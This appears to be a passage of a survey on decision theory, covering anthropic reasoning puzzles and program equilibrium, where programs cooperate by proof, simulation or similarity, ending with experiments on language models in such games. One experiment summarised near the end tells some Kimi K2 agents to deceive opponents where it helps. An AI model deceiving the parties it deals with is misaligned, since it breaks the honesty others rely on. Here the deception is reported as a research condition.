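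Suppose he holds fixed what he does at the other junction, as CDT requires. Then

exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

continue now: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6.

He has no reason to depart from his plan. But if he assumes he is choosing p for both junctions, he values his trip at 0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p), which is highest at p = 1/3. Changing p also changes his credence about where he is, and the p he would choose matches the p his credence is based on only at p = 4/9. Judged from the start, that plan is worth about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for his original plan. He makes the same mistake as the thirder with EDT who took the $30 bet, because he counts the second junction once in his credence and again in his choice.

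A halfer can avoid this. The driver was certain to reach a junction, so on a halfer's view, reaching one doesn't change the probabilities he assigns to the ways the trip could end. If he also treats his choice as applying to both junctions, he values every p as he did beforehand and keeps to 2/3. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines a kind of equilibrium for each of the matching combinations: CDT with a general form of thirding, and EDT with a general form of halving. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide in any problem where nobody can face the same decision twice in one run without knowing it.

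Piccione and Rubinstein proved that a driver who thinks like a thirder and controls only his present act never has a reason to depart from the best plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that this is the correct way to think and that there is no paradox, because the driver can't determine at one junction what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they asked, as an evidentialist would, what "mysterious psychic process" would lead the driver to think that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later.

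Their theorem also requires that the driver can randomise. If he can't, his best plan is always to continue, which is worth 1. At a junction, he would think he was equally likely to be at either one, so exiting would seem to be worth 2. But if he is the kind of driver who exits at junctions, he must be at the first one, so he should continue.

Even when an agent can randomise, CDT may allow bad plans as well as the best one. In Conitzer's game with three wakings, the best plan is to press Right with a probability of about 0.15, which has an expected value of $221, and CDT allows it. But if the agent expects to press Right at all her other wakings, CDT also allows her to always press Right, which gets her $100.

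In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer try to extend the theorem to cases where other parties resemble the agent without being exact copies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who chooses twice and forgets the first time. Theodora's probability of cooperating depends on Dorothea's as if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea before each choice and usually followed the majority. Dorothea can therefore reason as if there were six simulations and one real Dorothea, with a credence of 1/7 that she is the real one. With these credences, CDT permits the plan she would have chosen in advance.

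This goes further than Neal's point about predictors that actually simulate the chooser. Nobody is running simulations of Dorothea, so a causal decision theorist might reasonably refuse to believe that Dorothea could be one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should treat anything certain to act as it does like a copy of itself. The method also fails in some problems where another party's behaviour changes abruptly at some value of the agent's probabilities, because no reasonable self-locating credences make CDT agree with the best plan.

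### Choosing without anthropic probabilities

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposes making decisions without self-locating credences. At each waking, he offers Beauty a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks how much she should pay for it. To answer, he uses only the coin's ordinary chance of 1/2, the fact that she will make the same choice at every waking, and her preferences.

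Suppose she wants to raise as much money as possible for a cause. At a price of x, buying the coupon is worth

0.5 × 2 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should pay up to £2/3, as a thirder with CDT would. Now suppose she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as different people and cares about their average gain. Buying is then worth

0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.5 − x,

and she should pay no more than £1/2. She seems to bet like a halfer, but only because of what she wants.

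If she also includes outsiders in the average, her limit rises towards £2/3 as their number grows. With a hundred outsiders, it is about £0.66. Adding outsiders to a halfer's reference class has a similar effect on her credence.

Selfish agents are harder to classify. Armstrong considers a version in which one person is created after heads and two after tails. Someone who cares only about herself might still identify with whoever exists after heads, and then her limit is £1/2. If she instead gives no weight to a world in which the other person exists and she doesn't, her limit is £2/3.

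To cover agents who aren't identical, Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents could make. A linking is self-confirming if it is true whenever both agents believe it. "We will choose alike" is self-confirming for identical players in a prisoner's dilemma, since both will then cooperate. "We will choose differently" isn't, because identical players who believed it would still choose alike. An agent who follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the ordinary probabilities.

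Armstrong's theory can explain the presumptuous philosopher's bets without assuming she is confident that the larger universe exists. Suppose every observer can buy a coupon that pays out if the larger universe is real. Someone who cares about everyone's total winnings should pay almost the coupon's full value, even if she thinks the two universes equally probable, because a trillion times as many observers would win in the larger universe as would lose in the smaller one. But this doesn't tell a physicist which universe is real. Armstrong also admits that a causal decision theorist could object to treating choices as linked, and that agents who differ would need an agreed way to divide their gains.

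### Betting a share of one's wealth

The bets so far have had fixed stakes. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that someone who bets repeatedly should care about how fast her wealth grows, not about the expected value of each bet. If Beauty could stake any share of her wealth at even odds, she would maximise her expected wealth by staking everything on tails every time, and she would lose it all the first time the coin landed heads.

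Suppose she stakes a share f of her wealth on tails at each waking and nothing on Sunday. Judged before the experiment, the expected growth in the logarithm of her wealth is

(1/2) × log(1 − f) + (1/2) × 2 × log(1 + f).

For a thirder who considers one waking at a time, it is

(1/3) × log(1 − f) + (2/3) × log(1 + f).

The first expression is 1.5 times the second, so the same stake, f = 1/3, maximizes both. At that stake, her wealth grows by about 9% per experiment in the long run. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that make her wealth grow is immune to Dutch books, and that a halfer isn't.

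However, his halfer considers each waking's bet on its own, as a causal decision theorist would. A halfer with EDT would count the bet twice after tails, which gives the first formula and its stake of 1/3. A halfer with CDT would stake nothing, and a thirder with EDT would stake 3/5, which reduces her growth to about 1% per experiment. Maximising growth therefore makes the choice on waking match Sunday's plan only for the same two combinations as before, halfers with EDT and thirders with CDT. Conitzer's theorem already implies the match for thirders with CDT, because taking the logarithm of wealth turns multiplication into addition and so makes the game additive.

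## Programs that read each other's code: cooperation by proof

Two programs that can read each other's code can each try to prove what the other will do before choosing, whereas the twins in the prisoner's dilemma could only infer each other's move from their own.

### The program game

Suppose two designers each submit a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them. Each program receives the other's code as its input and outputs "cooperate" or "defect". Each designer then gets the payoff her program earns, using the table of 3, 2, 1 and 0. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither designer can gain by replacing only her own. If u₁(p, q) and u₂(p, q) are the two payoffs when p plays q, then (p, q) is a program equilibrium when

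u₁(p, q) ≥ u₁(p′, q) and u₂(p, q) ≥ u₂(p, q′)

for all programs p′ and q′.

DefectBot, a program that always defects, is in equilibrium with a copy of itself, because no program can get more than 1 against it. But there are better equilibria. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, character for character, and defects otherwise. If both designers submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one of them switches to a different program, the other's CliqueBot defects, and the designer who switched gets at most 1.

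This kind of cooperation is fragile. If one designer adds a comment or an extra space to her code, the two programs still work the same way but defect against each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could give her program a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

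Tennenholtz and later authors also proved "folk theorems", which show what payoffs the designers can get in equilibrium. In this game no equilibrium gives a designer less than 1, because she could always submit DefectBot. Any pair of payoffs that two programs can produce, and that gives each designer at least 1, is possible. The designers submit programs that play agreed parts against each other and defect against everything else, so a designer who switches gets at most 1. For example, if programs can randomise, Row's program might always cooperate while Column's cooperates three times in four. Then

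Row expects 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5

Column expects 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25,

and neither can gain by switching. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that designers will cooperate or that the terms will be fair.

### FairBot

A more flexible program would look at what its opponent does instead of how the opponent's code is written. Simply running that code can cause an endless loop, although more careful kinds of simulation avoid this.

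Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only truths, no opponent can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot.

The outcome when two FairBots play each other is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". As before, □A means PA can prove A.

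1. The second FairBot cooperates if PA proves that the first one will, so □A → B. Similarly, □B → A. PA can prove both of these from the programs' code.
2. Together they give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. If PA can prove "A and B", it can prove each half separately. So □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. From steps 2 and 3, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft.

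The first four steps show only that the FairBots will cooperate if PA can prove that they will, which seems compatible with mutual defection. Löb's theorem rules out defection, because whenever PA can prove a sentence of the form "if PA can prove X, then X", it can also prove X. The same theorem led an agent to take the smaller bill in the five-and-ten problem, but here it leads to cooperation because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

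The argument depends on what the programs do, not how they are written, so FairBots in different programming languages also cooperate. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if the systems share enough arithmetic for the argument to work in both.

Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium. A designer can get 3 only if her program defects while her opponent's cooperates, and FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so she can't improve on the 2 she gets from mutual cooperation. For the same reason, any two programs that cooperate with each other and that no opponent can exploit form a program equilibrium.

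### PrudentBot

FairBot gets 2 against CooperateBot but could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault, because something that isn't an agent can play CooperateBot's part. They imagine someone with a cold deciding whether to stay at home. The virus could mutate into a form that would put her in hospital, but almost certainly won't, whatever she does. With suitable payoffs, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting her friends, which nobody thinks she should do.

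Their second program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second condition because it cooperates with DefectBot.

FairBot meets the second condition, but proving this requires the extra axiom. PA proves that DefectBot defects. If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot finds no proof and defects. PA can't complete this argument because it can't prove its own consistency, but PA+1 can. PrudentBot's choice against FairBot then depends only on the first condition, and the argument for two FairBots applies with little change. PrudentBot meets the second condition for the same reason, so two PrudentBots cooperate. If PrudentBot used PA for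 both conditions, it would defect against a copy of itself.

The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it plays the program at the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every opponent here. But no program does best against every possible opponent, because someone can always write an opponent that punishes it. For example, TrollBot cooperates only with programs that PA can prove cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against it and PrudentBot gets 1.

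PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program searches only for proofs about how its opponent responds to it, and PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, then the program must also cooperate with CooperateBot. This is because PA can then prove that FairBot cooperates in return, so the program cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot.

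### Proofs of limited length

FairBot and PrudentBot, as defined so far, may have to look through infinitely many proofs, which no real program can do. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that end. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use a simple form of it. Let p[k] be a statement about a number k, and let □ₖp[k] mean that p[k] has a proof of at most k characters. Suppose that a formal system proves

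□ₖp[k] → p[k]

for every k above some number. Then there is a threshold above which it proves p[k] for every k.

A single proof covers every k above the threshold. Applying it to a particular k adds only about as many characters as it takes to write k, so for large enough k the whole proof fits within k characters. The theorem assumes that the system can check a proof without needing a vastly longer one.

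Critch and colleagues apply the theorem to two programs:

- DupocBot(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects.
- CupodBot(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will defect against it. Otherwise it cooperates.

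DupocBot is a FairBot with a limited proof search. If a short enough proof exists that DupocBot cooperates with itself, it finds the proof and cooperates. The theorem then implies that two DupocBots cooperate when k is large. The same reasoning with "defects" in place of "cooperates" shows that two CupodBots defect.

Most people expect the opposite. CupodBot seems nicer because it cooperates by default and never defects against a program that cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, and around 95% guessed that both would find no proof and defect. Respondents usually reasoned that a proof that one DupocBot cooperates would have to contain a proof that the other does, and so on without end. The proof of Löb's theorem avoids this regress by using a sentence that refers to itself.

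The size of k can change the outcome. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters, while a CupodBot that can search through proofs of up to a billion characters finds one and defects. The theorem shows that two DupocBots cooperate above some value of k, but doesn't give that value. Running time is also a problem, because trying every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But two DupocBots that happened to try the right proof first would finish almost at once.

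Critch and colleagues suggest that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should first adopt policies like DupocBot's. If two companies each had a policy of cooperating once they knew the other would, they could then rely on a signed statement that both are ready to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues are more cautious, saying that their results have no direct implications for people and don't apply straightforwardly to governments or companies, partly because real players can't exchange code with perfect reliability.

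### DupocBot against CupodBot

The 2022 paper lists ten open problems. Six of them call for new theory or new programs:

- Is there a more intuitive proof of Löb's theorem?
- Can the logic of provability keep track of proof lengths?
- Can software report how long a proof each program needs to find?
- Can DupocBot run on an ordinary computer?
- When does a population that contains DupocBots evolve to reward cooperation that is easy to verify?
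- Can a program aim for mutual cooperation, and failing that for mutual defection, in a game with a third and more harmful action?

Three more ask what a particular pair of programs does, and the last asks whether a PrudentBot with a limited search exists.

One of these pairs is DupocBot and CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when k is large. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they act in opposite ways. If they do, DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But Critch and colleagues pointed out that exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs doesn't exchange them inside the software that checks the proofs, so a proof about one action might be longer than the matching proof about the other.

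Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, close the gap by specifying a formal system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of PA with two extra symbols, one for each action. An extra axiom says that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without saying which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it, and every symbol counts as one. The argument then runs as follows:

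1. Take any proof and exchange the two action symbols throughout. The logical steps are still valid, the axioms of PA don't mention the symbols, and the extra axiom comes in both orders. The result is therefore a proof of the exchanged statement, with the same length.
2. DupocBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". Exchanging the actions throughout, including in the programs' code, turns this into "DupocBot defects against CupodBot", which is what CupodBot tries to prove.
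3. So with the same limit k, either both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false, and the system proves only truths.
5. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds for every k, not just large ones. With the usual payoffs, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot gets 0. But the first step depends on how Duclaux and colleagues built their system. They had to choose the terms that name programs so that swapping the symbols inside a name gives the name of the swapped program. In a system that encodes the two actions differently, the original conjecture could still be false.

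### The other problems

Duclaux and colleagues also corrected a claim about a program called DIMCID, which defects if it finds a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" and otherwise cooperates. Critch and colleagues had said that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot, but it defects against every program once k is large enough. If there is a proof that DIMCID defects, then "if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects" is also provable, because its first part is provably false. DIMCID would then find this proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, it therefore defects against any opponent.

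This is the same kind of spurious proof as in the five-and-ten problem. It also answers another of the open problems, the one about DupocBot and DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID will cooperate, and it defects too.

A related program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". It avoids DIMCID's problem because acting on the proof makes the "if" part true, so its opponent also cooperates. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) lists two CIMCICs among the pairs that cooperate in equilibrium.

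No one yet knows what happens when CupodBot plays CIMCIC. Both may cooperate, both may defect, or CupodBot may cooperate while CIMCIC defects. The answer depends on whether certain proofs fit within the limit. Sometimes one program has to prove that another's search failed, and this may take a longer proof than any the failed search considered. Duclaux and colleagues show that if the proofs do fit here, that would settle the open question in logic of whether the system can prove, in about n symbols, that no proof of n symbols or fewer leads to a contradiction.

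The same question affects PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that applies the limit k to both of its searches. Whether this version cooperates with itself or with DupocBot depends on whether a proof that a search failed fits within k. The original PrudentBot avoided this difficulty by using PA+1 for its second condition, but a program with a limited search has no stronger system to use, only a larger limit. The cooperation between PrudentBots in the table above may therefore not carry over to programs that could actually run.

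Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a programming language in which a small piece of software verifies every step of a proof. These include the limited version of Löb's theorem, the argument about exchanged actions and the corrected claim about DIMCID. They proved the outcome of 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's game against itself. For the other nine, they proved how the outcome depends on whether certain proofs fit within the limit. They also proved that a system like theirs can check its own proofs using limited resources, which Critch and colleagues had assumed.

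AI systems wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of Lean. Lean checks the proofs regardless of who wrote them, so AI authorship is not a reason to doubt them. Lean can't check whether the definitions mean what they were intended to mean, so a reader still has to examine those, and must also trust the library of mathematical logic on which the work builds. Nobody ran these searches to see what the programs do, because they would take far too long.

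### Why causal reasoning is enough

Program equilibrium is a concept from classical game theory, a Nash equilibrium of the game that the designers play. A designer can justify her part in it by considering only what her choice causes. Suppose her opponent has submitted FairBot. If she submits FairBot too, her opponent's program finds a proof that hers cooperates, so it cooperates and she gets 2. If she submits DefectBot, it finds no such proof and defects, and she gets 1. CDT therefore recommends FairBot over DefectBot. Defecting dominates cooperating in the original game, but DefectBot doesn't dominate FairBot, because the program she submits affects her opponent's move.

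Cooperation by proof assumes that the code the opponent reads is the code that runs. If a designer could secretly replace FairBot with DefectBot after the other program had read it, she would get 3 instead of 2, and the usual argument for defecting would apply again.

Barasz and colleagues see a closer link with acausal decision theory. They compare the game to Newcomb's problem and say that alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work. The comparison fits best if we ask what a program should do once it is running and can no longer affect its opponent's move. But FairBot doesn't need a decision theory at that point, because it just follows the rule its designer chose. The designer is like a causal decision theorist who, before the predictor makes a forecast, binds herself to take one box.

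Acausal reasoning could still matter when the designers choose their programs. Two FairBots are an equilibrium, but so are two DefectBots, so the designers need some other basis for choosing between them. A designer who treats her choice as evidence about the other designer's choice has an extra reason to submit FairBot. But a causal decision theorist choosing among the four programs in the table also has a good reason to submit a program that can cooperate, since PrudentBot never does worse against those four than DefectBot and sometimes does better.

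Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population would reach without anyone reasoning about it. In their simulation, eight kinds of program met at random, and those that earned more than average became more common. Every population they tried reached full cooperation when they assumed that proofs of failed searches don't fit within the limit, and 95.9% did when they assumed that such proofs do fit. The figures also depend on which programs are available at the start. With a library of ten programs instead of eight, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

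## Cooperation by simulation, similarity and partial information

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code, which is often easier than proving something about it. For example, it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will output, but anyone with a copy can run it.

### Programs that run each other

The simplest version of cooperation by simulation fails. Suppose a program runs its opponent's code against its own and copies the resulting move. If two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. No run can finish before the run it started, so neither program ever makes a move.

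Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with a program known as the ε-grounded Fair Bot:

1. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at its opponent.
2. Otherwise, it runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the move.

When two of these programs meet, each run has a probability ε of being the last. Counting the original program, the chain has exactly n runs with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ × ε, so its average length is

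Σ n × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ × ε = 1/ε.

With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs. The last run always cooperates and every earlier run copies it, so both programs cooperate. They would still cooperate if their designers had chosen different values of ε or written the code differently.

With the payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, DefectBot gets 3 if the grounded program cooperates outright and 1 if it copies. DefectBot therefore expects

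3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε,

while another grounded program would get 2. Switching to DefectBot pays only if ε is above one half.

No other program can gain by switching either. Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability q. The grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. In this payoff table, a player's own cooperation always costs her 1 and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 to her, so the opponent expects

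1 − q + 2 × (ε + (1 − ε)q) = 1 + 2ε + q(1 − 2ε).

If ε is below one half, this rises with q and reaches 2 when q = 1, so two grounded programs form a program equilibrium.

A larger ε saves computing time but makes the program easier to exploit. Its expected payoff against DefectBot is only 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05 and 0.5 when ε is 0.5, compared with 1 for FairBot. Like FairBot, the program fails to exploit CooperateBot.

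Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. He shows how to turn strategies for other repeated two-player games into programs that play a single round and proves that the programs inherit properties of those strategies.

### What simulation can sustain

This method runs into trouble with three players. Suppose each run stops with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the other programs. If h is the probability that a run ever finishes, then

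h = ε + (1 − ε)h²,

and for ε below one half the answer is h = ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, the programs finish only about 5% of the time. A shared source of random numbers solves this problem. If all the runs at the same depth use the same random number, they all stop together, and the programs are certain to finish.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prove a folk theorem for simulation-based programs that share a source of randomness. Without shared randomness, their programs still have a much wider range of equilibria than Oesterheld's earlier ones. But they prove that simulation-based programs without shared randomness can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's folk theorem, which relies on programs that compare code.

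Simulation has the advantage of treating programs alike if they act the same, so an extra space in the code does no harm. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld told Filan that this kind of robustness is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition. For instance, it is unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time. With ε = 0.05, the grounded program would cooperate with that opponent about 95% of the time, and the opponent's expected payoff would be 1.955 instead of 2.

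### Seeing only a similarity score

Simulation requires access to the opponent's program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and four colleagues study programs that receive only one number, which measures how different the two programs are.

A simple example shows how this can be enough. Each designer picks a threshold, and her program cooperates if the reported difference is no greater than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If both designers pick 1, both programs always cooperate and each designer gets 2. Suppose one of them lowers her threshold to 1 − d, where d is at most 0.5. The reported difference rises by d, so the other program cooperates with probability 1 − d and hers with probability 1 − 2d. She expects

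1 − (1 − 2d) + 2 × (1 − d) = 2,

so she gains nothing. If she lowers her threshold further, or raises it, she does worse.

Oesterheld and his colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games. Any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff her opponent could force on her is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The measure can vary with the outcome, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular measure will support cooperation. They also prove that in some symmetric games, including the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff if the measure meets certain conditions. Tennenholtz's theorem, by contrast, allows many equilibria with unequal payoffs.

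### Beliefs in place of code

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. A "transparency map" determines this belief from the program the opponent's designer submits. At one extreme the belief identifies the opponent exactly, and at the other it is the same whatever the opponent is.

In their experiments, a program cooperates if it assigns a total probability of at least α to opponents it would cooperate with if it could identify them. They call α the program's caution. Suppose a version of DupocBot assigns a 70% probability to facing another DupocBot and 30% to facing DefectBot. It cooperates if α is 0.6 and defects if α is 0.8. At 0.6, DefectBot can exploit it, which never happens to the original DupocBot.

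Duclaux and colleagues prove that partial information makes no difference if players can deviate without detection. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program she might submit, any belief it might receive and any act, she could submit another program that looks the same to her opponent and performs that act. The proof is short:

1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and that Row's program plays a while Column's plays b.
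2. Let x be Row's best act against b.
3. Row could submit a program that looks the same to Column's program but plays x.
4. Column's program would receive the same belief as before, so it would still play b.
5. Since Row can't gain by switching, a must already be as good against b as x is.
6. The same is true of Column, so a and b are a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The theorem therefore implies that both programs defect in the prisoner's dilemma. For example, if a program's belief depends only on how its opponent behaved on a list of test inputs, a designer can submit a program that passes every test and defects in the real game. The theorem covers only equilibria in which neither designer randomises between programs.

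Duclaux and colleagues then tested intermediate levels of transparency in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. They used the same eight programs as in their simulation with full transparency. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. In one set of trials, programs were hard to tell apart if they behaved alike, and in another if their code was similar. For each combination of transparency and caution, Duclaux and colleagues listed the equilibria and repeated the population simulation.

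At each level of caution, full cooperation appeared at a sharp threshold of transparency. With α = 0.8 and beliefs based on behaviour, at a transparency of 0.47 every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for beliefs based on behaviour and 0.07 for beliefs based on code. With α = 1, cooperation required full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling.

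The thresholds depend on the eight programs and on the assumption that proofs that a search failed don't fit within the programs' limits. Under the opposite assumption, populations still cooperated at high transparency, but there was no single threshold. Duclaux and colleagues don't claim that more transparency always helps, because transparency also changes what every program receives and so how it acts.

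### Tournaments between programs

When people wrote programs to play each other, reading code helped much less than the theorems suggest. In a 2013 tournament on LessWrong, each program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored this code and played at random. A second tournament in 2014 built simulation into the programming language, which made it easier to run an opponent safely.

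Oesterheld recalls that in an early tournament, around 2014, many programs only checked whether the opponent's code contained certain words. He thinks the winning program contained the right words but defected anyway. Filan entered a later tournament for short JavaScript programs and thought such checks were better than nothing for entrants who couldn't write anything cleverer. These results show that a stranger's code is hard to analyse under tight limits. The entrants hadn't settled on programs that were best responses to each other, so the results aren't evidence against the theorems about equilibrium.

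### Language models as programmers

Language models may be better at reading code than these programs were. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

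Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, each agent submitted a program that played ten rounds, and before writing the next one it could read the opponent's last program. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten matches.

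The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and all three kinds generally did best against the cooperative agents. The agents' programs analysed the opponent's code most at the first stage and later relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and more like tit for tat. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate evolution, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

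Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over repeated rounds without anyone reading code, and it is common in the texts that language models learn from. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the cooperation was due to transparency. It also doesn't distinguish between the decision theories, because an agent's program has ordinary causal effects on its opponent's later moves.

### Strategies in plain English

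Glass replaced code with short documents in English. In his game, a "dictator" either shares 60 units equally with a recipient or takes them all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's document implies. The utility of receiving v is ln(1 + v), so sharing costs the dictator

ln 61 − ln 31 ≈ 0.68

and gives the recipient ln 31 ≈ 3.43, about five times as much. Nine strategies played every role against each other and against themselves, which required 81 decisions. Two other language models agreed with 79 and 78 of these.

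Mirror, a strategy that shares with anyone who would share with it, scored highest with 59.1. A strategy that always shares scored 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4. Mirror's instructions don't determine what it does against a copy of itself, since it would be consistent for both to share or for both to take. FairBot's cooperation with itself follows from Löb's theorem, but here the language model chose to share. Glass acknowledges that this choice depends on the model and not on the strategy.

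Glass claims that the game rewards functional rather than causal decision theory (CDT). He argues that CDT, applied to each decision separately, would always recommend taking to someone who cares only about her own payoff. But the players choose documents rather than making each decision separately, and each document causally affects how other dictators treat its author. A causal decision theorist who expected these opponents would therefore choose Mirror over always taking. The ranking also depends on the nine strategies Glass included, as he points out, because someone could always add a strategy designed to punish the winner.

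### Telling language models how similar they are

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a case in which the theories disagree. Kundu and colleagues told language models how similar they were to the other player in a single prisoner's dilemma. This similarity score was fixed before the model chose, so defecting could not affect it or the other player's move. In the games that Oesterheld and his colleagues studied, by contrast, changing a program changes the score its opponent sees.

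Kundu and colleagues tested nine models at similarity scores from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 and collected ten answers for each case. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of its answers at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

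Some models treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperation is then better above 50%, the same threshold as for similar twins. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 75%. Both calculations fit a switch between 60% and 80%. The models' written reasoning was usually based on their own payoff and rarely on the players' total welfare.

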